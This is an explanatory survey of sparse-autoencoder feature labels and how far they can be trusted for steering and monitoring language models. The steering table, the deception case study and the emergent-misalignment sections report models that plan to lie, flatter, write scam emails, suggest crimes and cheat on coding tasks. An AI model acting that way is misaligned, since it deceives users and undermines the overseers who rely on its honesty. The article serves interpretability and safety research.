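# Steering and monitoring language models by labelled features: how far the labels can be trusted

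## How a catalogue of labelled features is made, steered and monitored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers train it on large quantities of text and do not write its inner workings by hand, so nobody can tell from its code why it gave one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the numbers inside the model while it runs. One of the field's main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that breaks those numbers down into thousands or millions of *features*. Each feature is active on only some passages of text, and researchers give it a short *label*, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "AI self-disclaimer". A *feature catalogue* is a collection of features with their labels and example texts.

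Researchers first made catalogues of features to understand models, and have since proposed using them to control models. In *steering*, an operator turns a feature up or down while the model runs. The best-known example is Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude of 2024, a chatbot that kept bringing up the bridge. In *monitoring*, the operator leaves the model unchanged and sets an alarm for when a feature becomes active. Labels make both methods attractive because they let an operator search for the relevant features. Someone who wants a model to flatter its users less would search the catalogue for "flattery" and turn down the features it returns. Whether labels are reliable enough for this is in dispute, and much of the dispute stems from how features and labels are made.

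### Activations and neurons

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the *activation*. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers; the larger Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and activations of 5,120, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The layers share a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. If someone changes the vector halfway up the stack, every later layer computes from the changed version, which makes steering possible.

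Most *neurons*, the individual numbers in an activation, respond to more than one concept. Researchers who looked at the passages on which a given neuron is active usually found a mixture of unrelated subjects, and they call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting these directions overlap a little. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps do limited harm because any one passage involves only a few concepts, but they mean that every neuron takes part in many directions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesised cause, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*,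 note that some researchers dispute that concepts are directions at all.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

If concepts are directions, the task is to find the directions without knowing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to take activations apart and put them back together. It has two halves. For an activation x, the encoder computes

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

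x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

The vector z has one entry for each feature, and there are many more features than neurons. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B, for example, turn 4,096 numbers into about 64,000. The entry z_f is the strength of feature f on the current token. The SAE learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. The function σ sets weak values to zero, so that no entry of z is negative and most are exactly zero. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets all negative values to zero. The Qwen SAEs keep the 50 or 100 strongest features and set the others to zero. Google's SAEs use JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

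Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the number of active features times a penalty λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and none of them would have to mean anything. A high penalty limits it to a few features per token, and the reconstruction is best when each one matches something that recurs in the text. In the Qwen3-8B SAEs that keep 50 features active per token, those 50 are fewer than one in a thousand of all the features. The reconstruction is never perfect, and steering has to account for the error e = x − x̂, as described below.

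A feature thus has two parts, which the SAE learns separately. Column f of W_enc, with its offset and threshold, is a detector that determines when the feature is active and how strongly. Row f of W_dec, written d_f below, is the direction that the feature adds to the activation when it is active. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as detective and the decoder as generative. They consider the decoder row the better representation of the feature, since a good detector may also use numbers unrelated to the concept. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) initialise each SAE's W_enc as the transpose of its W_dec, then let the two diverge during training.

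The features an SAE learns may not be the model's own concepts. Lieberum and colleagues therefore call them "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts the model is thought to have, but most of the literature uses "feature" for both. The designer chooses the number of features, and a larger SAE on the same layer produces a different list. Lieberum and colleagues measure quality by how sparse z is, how much of the activation the SAE reconstructs, and how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x. They add that the field has no agreed measure of the quality of an SAE or its features.

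### How a feature gets its label

Training an SAE produces features that are numbered but not labelled. For example, the feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) label "AI self-disclaimer" in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* is number 26221 of about 32,000 at layer 20 of a Qwen model. People can examine and describe a few hundred such features but not millions, so language models write the labels.

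Before the catalogues existed, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used the method in 2023 on the neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI team showed the much stronger GPT-4 some passages on which a neuron was active and asked for a short explanation. They then gave GPT-4 the explanation and had it predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a passage. The correlation between predicted and true activity is the explanation's simulation score. Anthropic took a similar approach to the SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, then made the procedure cheap enough for whole catalogues, and their open pipeline shows each step.

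They began by running text through the model and the SAE and recording every feature's activity. The text was a 10-million-token sample of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, cut into stretches of 256 tokens. The choice of corpus matters because a feature that is never active on it gets no label, and one that is rarely active is labelled from only a few examples. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features were never active on the sample, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. On a corpus closer to the SAE's own training data, only 1% were never active.

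For each feature, they then picked 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it was active, marked the active tokens, wrote the strength of activity after each passage, and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a concise description of the common pattern, which became the label. A million labels cost about $200. Researchers usually pick the *top-activating examples*, the passages with the highest activity. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling across the whole range of activity. Labels from top examples were shorter, more specific and better for ruling out passages on which the feature is inactive, but they fitted the weaker activations badly. Labels from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

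The last step is to score the label, and Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with simpler tests. For the *detection score*, a language model sees the label and a mixed set of passages and has to pick out those that activate the feature. For the *fuzzing score*, it sees passages with some tokens marked and has to judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. The two scores can differ, since a label that gives the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. In their comparison of labelling methods, they used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages for each feature, with the activating ones spread evenly over ten levels of activation strength, so guessing would score 0.5. One feature with a label about feminine pronouns and other signs that a woman is present scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, whose label amounts to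 "nouns that refer to people, places or ideas", scored 0.68 and 0.56.

Most labels lie in between. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, which it describes as similar to earlier results. It also finds the same weakness in coverage: labels written from the top examples miss weaker activations, sometimes because the strongest ones all come from one or a few languages. A typical label therefore helps predict when its feature is active, but the prediction is wrong about one time in four. The scores are reasonable proxies for human judgement. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their passages, the rank correlation with fuzzing was 0.69 and with detection 0.59. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 features with the same Llama model at roughly $600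 to $700, about thirty times the cost of writing the labels.

Every step in this procedure uses a corpus, which supplies the activity records, the examples for the label and the passages for the test. No step involves changing an activation and observing what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues call the resulting scores correlational, and they offer a separate score, based on interventions, for labels written from a feature's effects. A label with a perfect detection score describes the text that activates the feature very well, but the score provides no evidence about what happens when the feature's activation is increased.

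### The open catalogues

Training SAEs for a modern model is expensive, so most researchers use a few public releases. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the first Gemma Scope with more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. It contains over 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to the Gemma 3 models, and the Qwen Team at Alibaba released SAEs in spring 2026. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also list Llama Scope, a suite for Meta's Llama models, and an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire.

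| Catalogue | Language models | Features per SAE | Version of the model | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | base, with a few chat-tuned | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | base and chat-tuned | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 32,000 to 128,000 | base, except for one chat-tuned 27B | *Qwen-Scope* |
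| Goodfire's SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 19 | 65,000 | chat-tuned | Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen |

The column on versions matters because researchers often apply an SAE made for a base model to the chat-tuned version, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did for two of their three models. A base model has learned only to continue general text, and further training turns it into the chat assistant that people use. An SAE for a base model usually learns from text similar to the base model's own training text. Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens of it for each SAE, and Qwen-Scope used half a billion, according to Alibaba Cloud's announcement. McDougall and colleagues partly closed the gap between this text and chat by training each base-model SAE a second time, on real user prompts from two public datasets and the Gemma models' own answers to them.

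Users mostly find the labels on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can search features by label, see their top-activating examples and try steering with them. The post *announcing neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* explains that the site began as a place for people to contribute explanations of neurons and later moved to SAEs. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and four terabytes of data in March 2025, and by 2026 Neuronpedia advertised more than five terabytes in *Releases and Models*. Paulo and colleagues published their labels for several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 SAEs there. Judging by Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, one of the site's other labelling methods still follows OpenAI's 2023 recipe, giving the same kind of material to newer and much better models, such as GPT-5 nano in place of GPT-4.

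All of this remains in use. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and presented it as a tool for auditing AI agents and for work on problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Neuronpedia's demonstration of it focuses on safety-relevant features in the largest chat-tuned model. Since May 2026 the site has also hosted one Qwen-Scope SAE for Qwen3.5-9B (Neuronpedia, *qwen3.5-9b*). However, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team behind the release has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

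### Steering and monitoring as operations

Researchers steer with a feature in two main ways. The first is *clamping*, which fixes the feature's activity at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the procedure, which they take from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE encodes the activation x into z and decodes z into x̂. The operator computes the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, replaces z_f with α, decodes the edited z, and adds e back. The result goes to the next layer in place of x.

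The error term is there to protect everything the SAE failed to capture. If the operator passed on the bare reconstruction, the model would lose that part of the activation whether or not the edit did anything useful. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, the whole procedure comes down to one line:

x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f.

Clamping moves the activation along the feature's direction by the difference between the value the operator wants, α, and the feature's current value. Setting α to zero is called *ablation*.

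The second way is *additive steering*, which skips the encoder:

x′ = x + c · d_f/‖d_f‖.

To steer the model, the operator scales the feature's direction to length one, multiplies it by a coefficient c, and adds the result to the model's activation at every token. A negative c suppresses the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer this way, and so does the Qwen Team, except that it does not scale the direction to length one.

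Clamping changes a token's activation more the further the feature is from α, while addition changes every token's activation by the same amount. The difference is largest for suppression. Ablating a feature has no effect on tokens where it was inactive, but adding a negative multiple of its direction shifts those tokens too. Since z_f is never negative, this shift can produce an activation that no level of feature activity could.

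Steering strengths also do not carry over from one model to another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scaled theirs to the typical length of an activation at the steered layer. This was about 1,577 for their Qwen model, 772 for Gemma and 35 for Llama, so a coefficient of 10, the top of their range for Llama, would be negligible for Qwen. The best strength can also differ between features of the same model. Jørgensen and Hansen tried twenty values of α between 100 and 575 and chose the best for each feature separately.

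Monitoring needs only the encoder. A *feature monitor* computes z_f for each token and raises an alarm if

z_f > τ

for some threshold τ on any token. A low threshold catches more cases and produces more false alarms. It also means that the monitor responds to weak activations, which are the ones that labels from top-activating examples describe worst.

The Qwen Team built a detector of this kind for toxic text. For English, they took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples, counted how often each feature was active in each group, and kept the one to ten features with the largest difference. The detector flags a text as toxic if any of these features is active on any token. On 1,000 further examples, the best layer reached an F1 score above 0.90 in both models they tried. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged, and a perfect score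 is 1. Choosing the best layer on the test examples inflates the score somewhat, but a layer chosen in advance from the first 4,000 examples did nearly as well.

That is good evidence that SAE features can serve as detectors, but it is not evidence about labels, because the Qwen Team did not use any. They selected features by how the features behaved on toxic and clean examples, and they count it as an advantage that the method does not require interpreting the features first. An operator who searches a catalogue for "toxic" and monitors the features it returns is relying on the labels, which their test did not cover.

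### An example with small numbers

Suppose that activations have three numbers and the SAE has two features. (A real SAE has more features than the activation has numbers.) An automated pipeline has labelled feature 1 "bridges" and feature 2 "apologies". The numbers are invented:

- detectors, the columns of W_enc: (1, 1, 0) for "bridges" and (0, 0, 1) for "apologies", both with an offset of −2
- directions, the rows of W_dec: d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), both of length one
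- b_dec = 0, and σ replaces negative values by zero

The model reads a token and produces x = (3, 4, 1). The detector for "bridges" gives 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. The detector for "apologies" gives 1 − 2 = −1, which σ turns into 0. So z = (5, 0), which means that only the "bridges" feature is active on this token, with a strength of 5. Decoding gives x̂ = 5 × d₁ = (3, 4, 0), and the error is e = (0, 0, 1).

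With a penalty of λ = 1, the loss on this token is 2, made up of 1 for the squared error and 1 for the single active feature. Switching on "apologies" at a strength of 0.8 would cut the squared error to 0.36, but the second active feature would add another 1, raising the loss to 2.36. The loss is lower when a little of the activation is left unexplained, so the penalty keeps z sparse and e is not zero.

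Now the operator clamps "bridges" at α = 10. The edited reconstruction is 10 × d₁ = (6, 8, 0), and adding e back gives x′ = (6, 8, 1). Additive steering with c = 5 gives the same result on this token. The two methods differ on the next token, where x = (1, 0, 4) and "bridges" is inactive. Clamping adds ten units of d₁ and produces (7, 8, 4), while additive steering adds five and produces (4, 4, 4).

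A monitor on "bridges" with a threshold of 4 raises an alarm at the first token, where z₁ = 5, but not at the second, where z₁ = 0. If the operator clamps "apologies" at 10 on the first token and puts the monitor after the edit, the activation becomes (3, 10, 9) and the "bridges" detector gives 3 + 10 − 2 = 11. The reading more than doubles, although the operator did not change that feature, because the direction for "apologies" overlaps with what the "bridges" detector responds to. In a real SAE most overlaps are much smaller, but they can add up across tens of thousands of features.

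### From what activates a feature to what it does

The arithmetic gives the new activation at one layer exactly, but it does not show whether the model will then write about bridges. That depends on how all the later layers process the added (3, 4, 0), which neither the SAE's training nor the labelling procedure took into account.

Training does link the two halves of a feature. Because the loss rewards good reconstruction, d₁ has to be a useful ingredient of the activation on the tokens where the "bridges" detector responds. It is reasonable to expect that a direction the model itself produces on passages about bridges is also related to bridges in later layers, but the usual loss does not require this. McDougall and colleagues gave a few of their SAEs extra training that also takes the model's predictions into account, to favour features that matter for the output. Even this training aims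 only for all the features together to preserve the model's predictions, which is a weaker requirement than each feature alone having the effect its label suggests.

Monitoring and steering therefore require different information from a label. A monitor uses z_f, the quantity the label describes, so the main concern is whether the text being monitored resembles the corpus behind the label. Steering uses d_f, and the operator needs to know what effects it has. Researchers who study a particular feature often do check it by steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the standard practice as taking the label from the top-activating contexts and then steering that one feature at one typical strength. The millions of features that come straight from an automated pipeline do not get even that check. An operator who picks "AI self-disclaimer" from a search box and turns it down is assuming that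 a description of the text that activates a feature also describes what the feature does.

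## The case for controlling models through labelled features

In several well-known experiments, researchers labelled features based on the text that activates them, turned the features up or down, and got the behaviour the labels suggested. The case for feature control rests mainly on these experiments and on an argument about how researchers find features.

The older way to locate a concept inside a model is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier, on examples with and without the concept. The researcher has to decide in advance what to look for, and may guess wrong. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper that presented the Golden Gate Bridge feature, gives the example of Othello-GPT, a small model of the board game Othello. The model represents whether a piece on a given square belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, but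 researchers first assumed it would represent whether the piece was black or white. Training an SAE doesn't require such a guess. One training run yields millions of features, and finding a relevant one afterwards usually takes one or a few prompts, while every probe needs its own dataset.

Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches on a few concepts. They took the same few examples they had used to find each feature and computed a direction by subtracting the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them. In most cases, adding the direction also failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where steering with the feature had worked. They limit this result to situations with very few examples and say they have not rigorously compared features with other steering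 methods.

A feature also has example passages that a person can read, and a single search can find a feature that an operator can both monitor and adjust. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that if interpretability succeeded, operators could "simply deactivate or de-emphasize the undesirable parts of the model", such as cheating and deceiving. They could also monitor a deployed model through something close to a perfect brain scan.

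### A complete list of features

Testing a model's behaviour covers only the prompts that somebody tries. The most ambitious argument for labelled features is that they could provide assurance about all the others. Chris Olah of Anthropic and his colleagues call this idea *enumerative safety*. The plan is to "enumerate over all the features and check whether they are safe or not", according to the essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which traces it to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage, Olah and others, and to Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023).

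Templeton and colleagues would like to be able to establish, for example, that suppressing certain features provides high assurance that Claude will not give useful advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This claim would hold only if the catalogue of features were complete. If the model also represents such weapons through features that nobody has found, it could give the advice with all the listed ones switched off. The labels would also have to describe accurately how each feature affects the model's output, as well as the text that activates it, because a feature that is active whenever a text discusses a weapon may contribute little to an answer about making one. Finally, the effects would have to stay the same on untested prompts, in any language and however the request is disguised, because those prompts are the reason for wanting a list.

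Few people, even among those sympathetic to the research, claim that these conditions are met today. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that weak versions of the underlying idea are probably true, but that strong versions, which hold roughly that features account for everything a model computes, are probably untrue. Hyperdimensional quotes Olah himself warning that a large fraction of a neural network's contents may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

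### Golden Gate Claude and the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024, researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people actually used. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the chat-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

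To find a feature for a given concept, the researchers usually ran a prompt about it and looked at the most active features, using automated labels to sort through them. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was one for the bridge itself. The next most active were features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of other bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. For more abstract concepts, the researchers used sets of prompts and kept features that were active on all of them and inactive on contrasting ones. In some cases a Claude model wrote the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good.

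"Scaling Monosemanticity" checked the labels of four easily interpreted features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations fitted the labels very well, but weak ones fitted less well. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The paper found it harder to measure how reliably a feature is active on text that matches its label.

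Then they clamped features and compared the model's answers with its usual ones. The strengths below are multiples of the feature's highest observed activity.

| Feature | Clamped at | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | described itself as the bridge |
| Scam emails | 10× | wrote an email asking for $1,000,000, a request it otherwise refused |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | called a user a genius for having "invented" the phrase "Stop and smell the roses"; it otherwise pointed out that the phrase was old |
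| Secrecy | 5× | planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Errors in code | 3× | invented an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5× | gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault |
| AI assistant | −2× | answered that it was a person |

Golden Gate Claude let the public try the first of these effects. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety*, anyone who had played with it already had an intuitive sense of what SAE features can do.

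In these experiments, Templeton and colleagues interpreted the features using only text on which they were active, then steered the model on prompts where they were inactive. This setup matters to the dispute about labels because it tests whether a label based on what activates a feature also describes what the feature does. Templeton and colleagues regard the results as compelling evidence that their labels match the part each feature plays in the model.

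The evidence is narrower than that claim suggests. Researchers chose the features, out of millions, because they were interesting or easy to interpret. Most demonstrations compare a single answer before and after steering, without reporting a success rate over many prompts, though Anthropic systematically tested features related to social bias later in 2024. The steering strengths are also mostly several times higher than the feature's maximum activation on ordinary text, so the results show what the direction can do to the model but much less about what the feature does in normal use.

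One experiment by Templeton and colleagues came closer to normal use because it only switched features off. They gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated each active feature in turn, measuring how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effects were labelled Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These match the steps a person would go through to find the answer, so the labels fitted the features' role in the computation well. But a feature's activity was a poor guide to its effect. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

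Their case study on deception is harder to interpret. They asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. When they clamped this feature at twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty had the same effect. Supporters can fairly cite this as a success for examining features without a hypothesis, since few people would have thought to build a probe for inner conflict. But an operator who searched the labels for "honesty" to make the model more truthful would not have found the conflict feature, and one who read its label would hardly have expected turning it up to make the answer more truthful.

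The SAEs in "Scaling Monosemanticity" were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of its 34 million features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have a feature. The paper estimates that an SAE would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The researchers think they may be orders of magnitude short of all the features, and that finding them all with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. The model can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining others, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. This makes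 the model's activations easier to reconstruct but its concepts harder to list, because a dangerous concept may appear only as a combination of harmless features.

Templeton and colleagues caution that the existence of a deception feature proves little about safety, because a model can represent lying, or be capable of it, without lying to anyone. They write that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety. They also acknowledge that they might be wrong because a feature's effects could differ from what the text that activates it suggests, though they had seen no evidence of this at the time.

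### A feature behind emergent misalignment

The strongest safety result came a year later, from OpenAI's work on an unexplained behaviour. Betley and colleagues had found that *fine-tuning* GPT-4o (training it further, on a small dataset) to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

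To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's original training text. They then ran the original model and nine misaligned fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by their average rise in activity across the nine. They took 1,000 candidates from this ranking and applied additive steering to GPT-4o with each. For the most promising ones, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. This left ten features that made the original model misaligned when turned up and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when turned down.

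They interpreted the ten only afterwards. The strongest, which they labelled "toxic persona", was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a role. Turning it up made GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with their other tendencies.

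The feature also worked as a detector. Among the models the team examined, the rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones. This is partly built in, because some of the same misaligned models determined the ranking that the team used to find the feature. More impressively, when the team mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad examples. The standard evaluation found no misalignment until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation.

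*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) has since reported similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, which fits the explanation in terms of characters.

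Together these results are good evidence that some single directions can both increase and reduce behaviour that matters, and in more than one model. They are weaker evidence for trusting labels, because Wang and colleagues selected features by changes in activity and by the effects of steering, and wrote the labels afterwards. Two of their ten features are labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", which no one searching a catalogue for causes of malicious behaviour would have picked. The label "toxic persona" is also an incomplete description of its feature. Turning that feature up led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors.

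Wang and colleagues also say their task was relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grading model could recognise it, they had prompts that produced it, and the fine-tuning that caused it was brief. When they left out those prompts and compared activity on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100. But they do not know how to establish which features matter without a known behaviour to test against. Further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code was an alternative to steering, and it reduced the misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Their main hope is that SAEs can give early warning of misalignment that nobody has anticipated. Developers have since begun to use features in audits before release.

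### Feature steering as a product

Goodfire, an American start-up, argued that features could also be an everyday tool for software developers. It had a commercial interest in the argument, since it was offering access to a steering platform. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes an SAE for Llama 3 8B and an automated pipeline that labelled its features. The company trained the SAE on a public collection of chat conversations, which gave better features for chat than other data did. To decide which features to steer, it supplemented the labels with a method that estimates each feature's effect on the output.

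Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024) sets out the commercial case most fully. Goodfire argues that developers who write prompts are trying to activate certain features indirectly, and could set them directly instead. A prompt asking for concise answers tends to work or not work, while a feature's strength can be raised gradually. A company with ten groups of customers could adjust a few features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. Steering could also depend on what the model detects, so that a customer-service assistant would offer larger discounts to angry customers. Goodfire described the technique as "zero data, no-code fine-tuning", but said it cannot teach a model new facts. The post gives little evidence. It has a chart of how average answer length changes with the strength of a conciseness feature and a screenshot of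 a Llama model steered to discuss its consciousness, but no measured comparison with a well-written prompt.

In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to the post that it had deprecated its SAE demonstration and its programming interface. The notice gives no reason, but the company was not short of money. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Goodfire had become interested in other approaches. Its *Intentional Design*, published the same month, is about steering a model's training, and in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need several tools for different parts of a model. One of these tools avoids some of the faults of SAEs by representing a concept such as "rabbit" in several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.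 The company best placed to sell feature steering no longer sells it in that form, though the withdrawal does not show that the technique failed.

### Readable neurons and the problem of completeness

The newest argument for optimism, also from Goodfire, would make the SAE unnecessary. On 15 October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay disputing the usual explanation of why neurons look polysemantic. According to long extracts in the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata now thinks that models rarely pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. In his view, most neurons have one main function and acquire related ones as they generalise. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron, in an image model, was long a standard example of an arbitrary mixture because it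 responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata interprets it as a detector of a pointed V shape.

Cammarata estimates, from what he calls a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive and negative sides of neurons, counted separately) have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The Hindustan Times reports that in GPT-2 XL, a much older model, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in 2023 but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The newsletter cautions against reading the results as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. The results are also in some tension with earlier Anthropic work. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write and test the explanations, and found the features considerably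 easier to interpret. Cammarata would attribute the neurons' poor results to the tools of the time.

If he is right, enumerative safety seems closer in one respect. Neurons are the model's own parts, so a list of them is complete from the start and leaves no reconstruction error. But a list of readable neurons would not give an operator a single control for deception. Cammarata expects the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a fine structure that no one will know in advance, and thinks understanding the whole network may be easier than extracting one such concept from it.

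The audit also leaves open whether a neuron's description matches what the neuron does. The extracts and press reports describe neurons by the text or images that activate them, and mention no experiment in which Cammarata changed a neuron in Qwen3-32B and measured the effect. They do not rule out such an experiment, and the technical companion paper has not yet appeared. Until it does, the 90% is best read only as an estimate of how many neurons have a coherent description.

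Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata counts too many neurons as having a single meaning. His more basic objection, according to the Hindustan Times, is that understanding part of a neuron's behaviour does not guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could, combined with a representation of socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. Checking parts one at a time would miss this even if every label were true, and checking combinations quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs.

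## The case that labels say when a feature fires, not what it does

The main objection to controlling models through labels is that a label describes a correlation, while control depends on causation. The label "coffee" means that, in some collection of text, the feature tended to be active where coffee came up. An operator who turns the feature down to get less talk about coffee assumes that changing the feature changes what the model writes. The correlation can hold even if that assumption is false, just as a barometer tracks the weather without affecting it.

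### Why the two can come apart

One reason is that, as the formulas in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) show, labels are based on activity from the SAE's encoder, while steering adds the decoder's direction, and training does not force the two to match.

Later layers may transform even a well-matched direction into something else, or not use it at all, since a model can encode information without using it for the task at hand. When the model does use the information, the label may not show how. The model's task is to predict the next token, so a feature that is active on the word "coffee" may be useful mainly because it makes "shop", "beans" or "table" more likely to follow. Turning the feature up could then produce those words rather than "coffee".

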